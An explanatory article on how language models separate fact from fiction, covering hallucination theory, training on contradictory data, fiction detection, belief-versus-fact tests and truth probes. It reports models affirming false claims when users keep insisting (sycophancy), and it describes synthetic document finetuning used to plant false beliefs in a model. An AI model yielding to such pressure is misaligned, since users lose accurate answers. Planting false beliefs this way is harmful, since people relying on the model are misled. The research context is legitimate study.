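# How AI Language Models Separate Fact from Fiction, and What Source Tags and Cross-Checking Add

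## What it means for a language model to tell fact from fiction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the ways a text might continue. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learned to do this from an enormous amount of writing, including accurate reports, honest mistakes, deliberate lies and many stories. If someone asks such a model where Sherlock Holmes lives, it will probably answer 221B Baker Street, London. Baker Street is real, but Arthur Conan Doyle invented Holmes, and when the stories first appeared the street's house numbers did not go as high as 221. Whether the answer is right depends on what the person wanted to know. "Telling fact from fiction" covers several abilities.

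### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the words "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable next time. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned it. If the model gave "Street" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.15 bits; at 0.01, it is about 6.6 bits. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the sentence comes from a detective novel or a land registry.

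Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a huge collection of text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the statements in that collection carry no true/false labels. The model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution. The accompanying research paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, proves that the pretraining objective would lead to a model that makes errors even if every training text were free of them, because some facts follow no pattern. A large model masters spelling rules because they recur everywhere, but it cannot work out the birthday of somebody's pet from anything else in the data. It can still produce a plausible date, and when a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

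Developers then finetune the pretrained model, meaning they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Finetuning can turn a program that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions, and it can add new information. In both stages, whatever the model learns ends up in its weights.

A model can also use a text without training on it. If a user pastes a chapter of *A Study in Scarlet*, the first Holmes novel, into the prompt, the model can answer questions about the chapter without any change to its weights. The chapter is then "in context". *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures both routes, training and context, by the number of bits that the stored material saves the model when it predicts the answers to later questions. But the same facts can be much more usable by one route than by the other.

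*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of its datasets describes made-up celebrities in single sentences, such as one saying that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". The researchers finetuned the model on sentences in which the name came first, then gave it a description and asked it to choose the matching name. Its accuracy was near zero because it always preferred names that had come at the end of sentences during training. With the entire dataset in context, the model got nearly all of these reversed questions right. But finetuning alone gave above-chance results on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger coherent structure. When the researchers added inferences that a model had drawn in context to the training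 data, finetuning did about as well as having the dataset in context.

When a novel is in the model's context, the model can use the title page, chapter heading and narrator's voice to interpret the claim about Baker Street. If the model saw the novel only in training, it no longer has the text when it answers. Its weights retain whatever helped with prediction, which may include the claim but not the signs that it came from a novel.

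### Four abilities that look like one

Next-token prediction rewards a model for recognizing a story as a story, since a page of dialogue between Holmes and Watson continues differently from an encyclopedia article about Marylebone. But genre is a poor guide to truth. Doyle's novels contain plenty of true statements about London, and a sober news report can be entirely invented. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a model make up events, people and places and describe them in news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, corporate documents and social media feeds. The style of these documents alone gives no reason to group them with novels.

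Judging whether a claim is true is a different task, because it concerns a single statement, whatever kind of text it appears in. "Baker Street is in London" is true and "Baker Street is in Paris" is false, but "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is harder to classify. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts statements about fictional cities, medicines and words into a third class, neither true nor false, because they refer to things that do not exist. The same class includes statements about entities that the researchers made up, which cannot have appeared in any model's training text. The fictional names are likely to have appeared there, some of them often. A model that used familiarity as a stand-in for truth would wrongly label the statement about Holmes as true, because his address is far better known than that of almost any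 real Victorian.

A language model also has to separate what is true in a story from what is true in the world. Philosophers have worked on this distinction for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* introduces it with Sherlock Holmes. "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" is not true as a claim about real detectives, yet it counts as true in reply to the quiz question "Who was Sherlock Holmes?" A common approach is to read the sentence as if it began with "in the Holmes stories" and then judge whether the whole sentence is true. People nearly always leave this prefix out in conversation, so a model has to work out from the question whether to supply it. Refusing to discuss Holmes's address would be as much a failure as telling a tourist that they could meet him there.

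Older models sometimes answered with details from a story even when the question asked about real life. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which tested a way to make a model's answers more truthful by altering its internal activity, includes several examples. When asked who lives at 4 Privet Drive in real life, the unaltered model answered that Harry Potter does. With the alteration switched on, a model still placed Holmes and Watson on Baker Street "in real life". Both answers matched the stories but presented them as fact. These are individual outputs from 2023, so they don't show how often models made this mistake.

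Knowing a claim is a separate matter from knowing where it came from. A person may be sure that Holmes lives at number 221B and have no idea whether they learned this from a novel, a film or a sign in a London street. Something similar can happen when a model is trained. Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish verbatim memorization, in which a model can reproduce the exact wording of a training passage, from factual memorization, in which it can answer questions about the content in other words. They report that models very often learn a fact without memorizing the wording of any document that contained it. In their experiments with invented facts, models gained least from structured lists of the facts and more from varied documents that conveyed them in different styles. Some of the results leave open whether the models had learned the individual facts or only the general character of the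 invented texts. If the pattern holds for training at large, models will tend to absorb best the claims that appear in many forms, and such claims have no single source to remember. Holmes's address, for example, appears in the novels and also in guidebooks, quizzes and articles about the museum that now displays the number.

Invented content enters a model's weights during pretraining without special treatment. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 210 billion tokens and mixed in texts about realistic but nonexistent entities. An algorithm checked at intervals how well the model was learning this material and adjusted the texts' frequency accordingly. The trained model answered 25% of the questions about those entities correctly. This score measures whether the model had learned the content, not whether it would also affirm that the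 entities exist. In general, a test of one of the four abilities is weak evidence about the other three.

### What researchers mean by "believe"

Much of the research in this area describes models as believing or disbelieving things, usually in reference to their behavior. In this sense, a model believes a claim if it consistently answers and acts as if the claim were true. A model that believed Holmes was a historical person would give his address when asked, but it would also include him in a list of Victorian detectives and might suggest an archive that holds his letters. Similarly, a model has "internalized" a training document if it treats the document's content as true when it later answers related questions.

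In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-beliefs" for states of roughly this kind. He grants that even simple systems can have them. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment qualifies, since its behavior fits the belief that the rooms have a certain layout, but nothing about minds follows from that. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a notion this easy to satisfy radically dilutes any claim made with it. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out what language models are. For experiments on training data, the low bar is mostly an advantage, because researchers can measure how a document changes a model's answers without first settling whether the model has a mind.

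A practical weakness of the behavioral definition is that pretending looks like believing. A model asked to play Dr. Watson will consistently talk about Holmes as a living friend, so one direct question establishes very little. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the depth of a belief by testing whether a claim carries over to related tasks, survives challenges and resembles true statements in the model's internal activity.

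Slocum and colleagues apply these tests to claims they planted deliberately through synthetic document finetuning, a method that several of the experiments on fact and fiction also rely on. Researchers choose a claim, have a language model write a large and varied set of documents that all treat it as true, and finetune another model on those documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. To plant the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, for instance, they would generate textbooks, news articles and academic papers from a world where this is true. Slocum and colleagues typically used 40,000 such documents per claim, along with the same number of ordinary web pages. Researchers could plant the claim that Sherlock Holmes was a real person in the same way, with obituaries, police records and biographies.

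### Why developers keep fiction in the training data

Despite the trouble stories cause, developers have mostly kept them in the training data. Novels have been included since OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, and about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction, according to an analysis in *The Atlantic* cited by Roland and So (2026) in *Generative AI & Fictionality*. Engineers commonly assume that fiction covers a range of social situations and ways of talking that other text lacks. Roland and So set out to check what fiction contributes.

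Roland and So used BERT, a model Google developed in 2018. Unlike a chatbot's model, BERT learns to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one version on two billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words from novels. Then they hid words one at a time in passages that neither version had been trained on and counted how often each version predicted the hidden word correctly.

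| Test passages | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

The version trained with novels thus did two percentage points worse on encyclopedia text and twelve points better on fiction. Part of the small loss may be due to having less Wikipedia text in its training. Even on Wikipedia articles, it did consistently better on a couple of dozen words, including pronouns such as "you", "she" and "them", the modal verbs "could" and "would", and the verbs "know" and "want". It did worse on some proper names. In the novels, the passages where it improved most all had several characters talking, touching or guessing at each other's intentions. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue. People who use chatbots expect them to follow conversations about what somebody wants or might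 have done, and a model gets little practice at that from an encyclopedia.

The study is limited as evidence for keeping fiction in training data. BERT is small and old by today's standards, the novels came from a single self-publishing website, and Roland and So measured how well the models guessed words, not how accurate they were about the world. Today's models learn from far more varied text, so other sources may now supply much of the dialogue that BERT got only from novels.

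Still, the Wikipedia-only version shows that removing novels does not remove falsehood. When Roland and So had it generate text, it produced an encyclopedia-style sentence about elections to the Lok Sabha in British India in 1902. The Lok Sabha, the lower house of independent India's parliament, did not meet until 1952. Removing novels would not remove Holmes either, since he has a long Wikipedia article.

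Developers who keep stories in the training data can try to help the model distinguish them from fact. They can attach a source tag to each training document, such as a web address, a domain name or a special token, so that a chapter of *A Study in Scarlet* comes with an indication of its origin. They can also add a verification pass, a separate step that checks claims against other evidence and then keeps, corrects or drops them. This step can check claims in the training data or in the model's answers, such as an answer that describes Sherlock Holmes as a former resident of Baker Street.

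## Why training on contradictory text can favor the true answer

Even without source tags or a verification pass, ordinary training gives a model some ability to separate true claims from false ones. Web pages constantly contradict each other, yet a model trained on them will often give the right answer where they disagree. This is partly because training favors answers that appear more often, and partly because errors tend to differ from one another while true answers agree. Training offers much less protection against errors that many pages repeat.

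### Counting answers

Suppose a thousand training documents give a birth year for Arthur Conan Doyle. Four hundred have the correct year, 1859, and the other six hundred are spread evenly over thirty wrong years, so each wrong year appears in twenty. A model that learned only these frequencies would minimize its average penalty by giving 1859 a probability of 0.4 and each wrong year 0.02.

The answer then depends on how the software chooses from these probabilities. If it draws at random in proportion to them, it will be wrong 60% of the time, as the documents were. If it always takes the most probable answer, it will be right every time, even though most of the documents were wrong. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws in proportion to the model's probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable answer.

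In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compare sampling at low temperature, which favors a model's most probable answer, to a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data. They prove that if all the sources cover the same questions, a model that gives each answer exactly as often as the sources do can never beat the best of them. They also trained models to predict moves in records of online chess games, leaving out players above a chosen rating. At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained only on players rated up to 1000 played at a level of about 1500. Weak players make different blunders, so each blunder gets few votes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its data.

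A model trained on contradictory text can get more facts right than any of the writers it learned from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated writers who produced paragraphs about fictional people and places, and finetuned the small model GPT-2 on those paragraphs. Each writer was right about only 20% of the facts, and their errors were independent. With 100 writers, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual writers.

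A model can favor the true answer even when most answers in its training text are wrong, as long as the true answer is more common than any single error. But this depends on the errors being independent, and people often copy errors from one another.

### When the true and false answers are equally common

If a true answer and a false one appear equally often in the training text, counting them can't show which is true. Training might still favor the true answer, because a model has to memorize random mistakes separately but can learn a rule that produces the correct answers. For example, one multiplication procedure yields every correct product. Coherent errors, which all follow from one false rule, wouldn't have this disadvantage, because the model could learn that rule too.

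Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions. The main collections contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary error, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the coherent condition, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c for expansions.

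Researchers usually measure a model's preference by pair accuracy, the proportion of problems on which it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. This is misleading when a problem has many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten wrong answers 0.05. Pair accuracy is 100%, because the correct answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong one. Yet the model has put half of its probability on wrong answers, as it would if it were merely reproducing a training set in which half the solutions were wrong.

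Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced, about twelve per problem on average, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false_i)).

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. A model that only matches the training frequencies scores 50% on this measure no matter how many forms the error can take, so a higher score indicates a preference for the correct answer. Each of the main results below is an average over four training runs.

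| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model preferred the correct solutions, but only by nine points, about a quarter of what pair accuracy suggests. Small models put some probability on answers that never occurred in training, and adding up many wrong answers counts all of it, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred falsehood. On a related set of problems with no errors in the training data, the correct answers' share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

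Models trained on coherent errors showed no preference for the truth at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When Krestnikov considered only problems whose true and false solutions were equally long, the shares rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

A second collection, in which the correct and incorrect solutions belonged to different problems, gave a share of 59.4% for random errors at 86 million parameters. Larger models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, were trained on similar mixtures and tested on unseen problems. Their shares were 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with coherent ones. The preference for truth persisted but did not grow with size. It may depend partly on the design, since a 413-million-parameter model of the older design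 reached only 51.2%.

The kind of error also affected the answers the models wrote. When always choosing the most probable next token, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. This gap could arise without any general preference for truth, because the correct answer can be the most probable one when the probability of error is split among many wrong answers.

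With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from matching the frequencies. When the errors were coherent, following a false rule, the preference for the false answer rose quickly as they became more common. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

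### Is the truth easier to compress?

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since the penalty in training equals the number of bits needed to encode each token. Under the theory of minimum description length, the best account of some data is the one with the shortest total encoding, counting both the rules and whatever they leave unexplained. If this is why models favor correct answers, they should favor them more strongly when the competing errors follow more complicated rules. Krestnikov tried to show this in two experiments, but neither succeeded.

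In the first, each type of problem had several false rules, one of which was picked at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. An earlier version of the paper presented the first increase as its main evidence for compression. But the share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The extra rules had only divided the same probability among more wrong answers.

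The second experiment used a single false rule, which added a number to the product of a and b. The value of a determined which number to take from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table takes more bits to store, so the share should have risen with table length if longer rules were at a disadvantage. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6% with one entry, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64.

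The table with one entry is also an exception to the main finding. Its false rule is consistent, yet models of every size preferred the correct answer, with shares from 55.6% to 63.0%. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, which may matter, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that models will choose an error as often as the correct answer.

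Another experiment suggests that what matters is whether a model can predict which error will appear. All its conditions used the same set of possible wrong answers for scoring, and only the method of choosing one for the training text changed. These are the shares at 474 million parameters:

| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
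| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.4% |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| By a sum of all the numbers, which models never learned to use | 54.8% |

The single-digit pattern was the easiest to learn, and it lowered the share from about 55% to about 43%. The contrast with random errors was similar at 3.08 billion parameters. Still, the correct answer held 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the pattern selected, so the models had not adopted the false system. The low share came from the other wrong answers in the set, so the models' arithmetic predictions may simply have become less certain.

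Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, replacing names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the coherent version, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not filter out the consistent substitution. With random replacements, they preferred the original in about 70% of pairs, but this result can't be interpreted because a typical paragraph had eight names to replace. That gave far too many possible false versions to add up, and a model that only matched frequencies would have preferred the original in nearly every pair.

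A false system may be easier to reject if it has to agree with something outside itself. When Krestnikov added checks against other kinds of problems to the coherent-error tasks, pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter model. Nobody has measured the share for this condition, so the rise could again come from splitting the wrong answers.

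These results all come from fairly small models, most of them trained on artificial mathematics. They suggest that training modestly favors the truth over unpredictable errors, but they give little reason to expect this when the errors are consistent with one another.

### Modeling the kind of author

Real text comes from authors with recognizable habits, which give a model a clue that Krestnikov's paired solutions lacked. A public health agency's page differs from a conspiracy website's in style, vocabulary and the other claims it makes. A model can more easily predict how each page continues if it can infer what kind of author is writing.

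Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to separate truth from falsehood without labels by grouping reliable authors into a "persona". No author is right about everything, but authors who are reliable in different fields may share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to group them, then predict what a reliable author would say on a new subject.

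To test this, they finetuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. As judged by another model, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Human judges found a smaller gain from training on true answers, from 32% to 58%. Training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

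Learning a fact about blood types can't teach a model a fact about the climate, so the finetuning must have changed something more general. It might have changed the model's persona, or it might have taught the model a habit of answering "no". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right reply. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness went only from 54% to 59%, a change well within the margin of error.

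An experiment with invented arithmetic allowed more control. Each training equation named its author and used a made-up operator that had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and another author nearly always used the false ones. Given a new author who had been truthful about three operators, the model predicted that this author would be truthful about a fourth. In the other version, every author whose use of all four operators appeared in training was right about some and wrong about others. The model then predicted a false answer from the same new author, because the most similar author in training was wrong about the fourth operator.

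The experiment shows that a model can treat an author as reliable on new subjects if its training data contain a recognizable group of reliable authors. Every equation included its author's name, which made the task easier, since web text often doesn't name its author. The experiment also doesn't establish which features identify reliable authors in real text. If those features are mostly stylistic, they would also make a model more likely to favor a well-written hoax. Later work looks more directly for signals of truth inside models.

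### Facts that follow no pattern

Neither voting nor recognizing authors helps with facts like the pet's birthday mentioned earlier, which can't be inferred from the rest of the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, first derived a minimum hallucination rate for such facts. OpenAI's research paper on hallucination generalizes the result by connecting the task of producing valid statements to the task of recognizing them.

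Take a collection of plausible statements, with a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from E. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem relates its mistakes on the test to the errors it generates:

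generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because otherwise the model could reduce its penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

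In the proof, both kinds of misclassification lead to false output. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error enough probability to generate it sometimes. If it rejects a valid statement, it has given that statement too little probability. With δ near zero, the missing probability must be on other rejected statements, most of which are errors when E is much larger than V.

For a birthday that appears in no training document, there are 364 wrong dates to one right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*, also prove a bound for facts of this kind:

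error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the fraction of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. Suppose 100 million examples are about birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then m is 364, the two middle terms add up to about 0.02, and a model with δ near zero must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

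The link between facts seen once and the error rate comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample turned up only once, then about a fifth of the next birthdays drawn will probably belong to people who weren't in the sample. The bound is therefore mainly about facts the model never saw, and the number of those can be estimated from the facts it saw once.

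Facts seen only once are also less reliable. If an obituary is the only source for a date and misprints it, no other document can correct the error, and no general rule would reveal it. In the experiments with invented facts described earlier, models also learned best from varied documents, which a fact with only one source lacks. By contrast, Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because each appears many times.

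Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely support the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data, but that link doesn't explain every error. Models have often invented books and articles, even though most real publications are mentioned in several places. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store references.

The bound also applies only to models whose probabilities still match their training text. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Further training can bring a model closer to this behavior, though the usual grading methods reward guessing.

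### Widely shared myths

The phrase "Elementary, my dear Watson" doesn't appear in any of Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, though many people believe Holmes said it. This error is hard for training to remove because the misquotation is far more common than any correction, and it nearly always has the same wording, so its probability isn't split among competing versions.

The statistical theory of hallucination doesn't rule out repeating falsehoods from the training data either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, emphasize that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a "fact" as any statement that belongs to the source of the training text. In this sense, a model trained on web pages that contain the misquotation would be reproducing a fact by repeating it. Das and Srivastava show that, under the framework's assumptions, hallucinating is almost the same as producing statements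 outside the training data. A model could therefore repeat a myth from its training data without hallucinating by this definition.

Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can overcome misconceptions shared by non-experts if people write more about the subjects they know. In their simulation, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about their own fields. For this to correct the Holmes quotation, people who have checked the stories would have to write about the phrase more often than everyone else does, which is unlikely. A model that recognizes different kinds of authors might still give the right answer when a question reads as if a Doyle scholar wrote it.

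Finetuning can help more directly. OpenAI's paper notes that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can include corrections for the myths they know about, and the TruthfulQA results suggest that some of the benefit extends to other myths. A consistent, unnoticed error is harder to correct, because the people who write and grade the finetuning answers may believe it too.

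## What models can tell when asked, and what their internal states show

A model may answer a question about Baker Street correctly and still fail to detect that a passage is fiction, that a concept does not exist or that a user merely believes something. Researchers can test for these abilities by asking the model directly or by checking whether its internal activity differs between true and false statements. Both methods reveal distinctions that the model's ordinary answers don't reflect.

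### Recognizing fiction by its style

Most fiction can be identified from its vocabulary alone. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, Piper and Zhou (2024) sorted the words of each text into 40 categories, such as body parts, animals and verbs of perception, and counted how often each category occurred. They then trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate fiction from nonfiction using only these counts. They scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of texts labeled fiction that were fiction, and the share of the fiction that the classifier found.

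The scores ranged from 0.886 for single pages from a historical library archive to 0.998 for fan fiction compared with true stories from Reddit. The score was 0.973 for novels published since 2001 compared with nonfiction from the same period. Words for bodies, touch and perception were among the best clues, since characters in novels look at things and reach for them far more often than people in works of history do. A finetuned version of BERT scored 0.80 on just one sentence and 0.90 on five.

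The random forest's success shows that the words a language model learns to predict contain a lot of evidence about genre, although the random forest was not itself a language model. This evidence can also be misleading. After training on pages from contemporary books, the classifier recognized only 67.5% of 100 simple stories by GPT-4 as fiction. Piper and Zhou then asked GPT-4 for made-up stories with many historical dates, social groups instead of individual characters, and no descriptions of bodies. The classifier recognized none of them. Training on folk tales raised the figures to 100% and 99.5%, apparently because GPT-4's stories resemble folk tales. Even identifying a text's genre correctly would not show which of its claims are true.

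### Questions about things that do not exist

In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 13 models wrote multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 academic subjects, then answered one another's questions. GPT-4o, for example, asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the texts of the Zorban faith. The writer of each question marked one of the four options as correct. Other models picked that option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They picked it 86% of the time when the writer had first composed a textbook paragraph about the concept, even though they never saw the paragraph. This agreement is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. The study also tested whether the models could recognize that the concepts were invented.

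Zhou and colleagues showed models the textbook paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. They also added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, which said the question had no answer because the concept did not exist. On average, models identified the paragraphs as fictional much more often than they chose the fifth option for questions about the same concepts. Models that could often spot an invented concept when asked about it directly still overlooked it when a question assumed it was real.

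The comparison isn't exact, since a paragraph offers more to judge than a question does. In the main test, the instructions also discouraged objections by telling models to reply with only a letter. Some objected anyway. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the questions that came without a paragraph, but 87% of those that a writer had based on one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but Holmes illustrates the general risk. A model that would call him fictional if asked might still name an archive when a user asks which one holds his letters.

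### When a user believes something false

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Sherlock Holmes was a real person. Do I believe that Sherlock Holmes was a real person?" The correct answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief, not about Holmes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) uses questions of this form to test whether models separate belief from fact. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions.

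All the models had trouble acknowledging false beliefs that the user stated in the first person. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% for true beliefs and 64.4% for false ones. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025) gives averages for models released before GPT-4o, in May 2024, and for GPT-4o and later models:

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
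| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, first person ("I believe that...") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, third person ("Mary believes that...") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were right about more than nine in ten false statements, so ignorance of the facts can't explain their results. They also handled Mary's false beliefs almost as well as her true ones, so they didn't lack the idea of a false belief. But they tended to correct the user's own false belief. A model that replies "No, Sherlock Holmes is a fictional character" has the fact right but hasn't answered the question it was asked. That mistake could matter a great deal in a conversation about a patient's delusions.

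A follow-up on the same set of questions, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), supports this explanation. It tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap in accuracy between factual and false claims was 50% when the user wrote "I vaguely remember", but −14% with "I seriously doubt", meaning the models did better on false claims. In many of their written-out chains of reasoning, the models checked whether the claim was true, and on false claims this checking was associated with lower accuracy. The models could do the task, but their habit of checking facts, which is useful elsewhere, interfered with it. Telling them not to check facts narrowed the gap and raised overall accuracy, while telling them to check lowered accuracy further.

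Models have improved at a related task, working out what different people know. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports results from a test that includes several versions of a question about the same situation and gives credit only if every answer is right. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 has since scored 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60, while people scored 87.5. The models often got some versions of a question right and others wrong, although all required the same reasoning. People did about equally well on every version.

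Repeated pressure can also change a model's answer. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a user kept insisting on a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the claim, and some models switched back and forth. Since answers vary with phrasing and pressure, researchers have looked for a steadier signal inside the models.

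### How a truth probe works

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each successive stage, or layer, of its computation. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether a statement is true.

To build one, researchers start with statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Surat is located in India" and "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the statement's last token. The next step is to find a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

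θ = (average activations for true statements) − (average activations for false statements).

For a new statement with activations x, the probe calculates the dot product θ · x. A higher value means the activations lie further toward the true side. Logistic regression, another common method, finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares several methods by fitting each probe on 80% of the statements and testing it on the other 20%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model.

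A probe's success on held-out statements is weak evidence that it detects truth if true and false statements differ in wording or if every statement has the same form. A better test is to try the probe on a new topic. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions pass this test, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the words. Both were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested on translations from Spanish to English. The word classifier's accuracy was 0.49, about chance, while probes on models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters reached 0.97. This suggests that the probes detect truth, since the two topics seem to have little else in common.

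But in the same check, probes trained only on "larger than" statements did poorly at judging "smaller than" statements. Their accuracy was 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the larger model. The probe that scored 0.07 got nearly every answer backwards, presumably because it had learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

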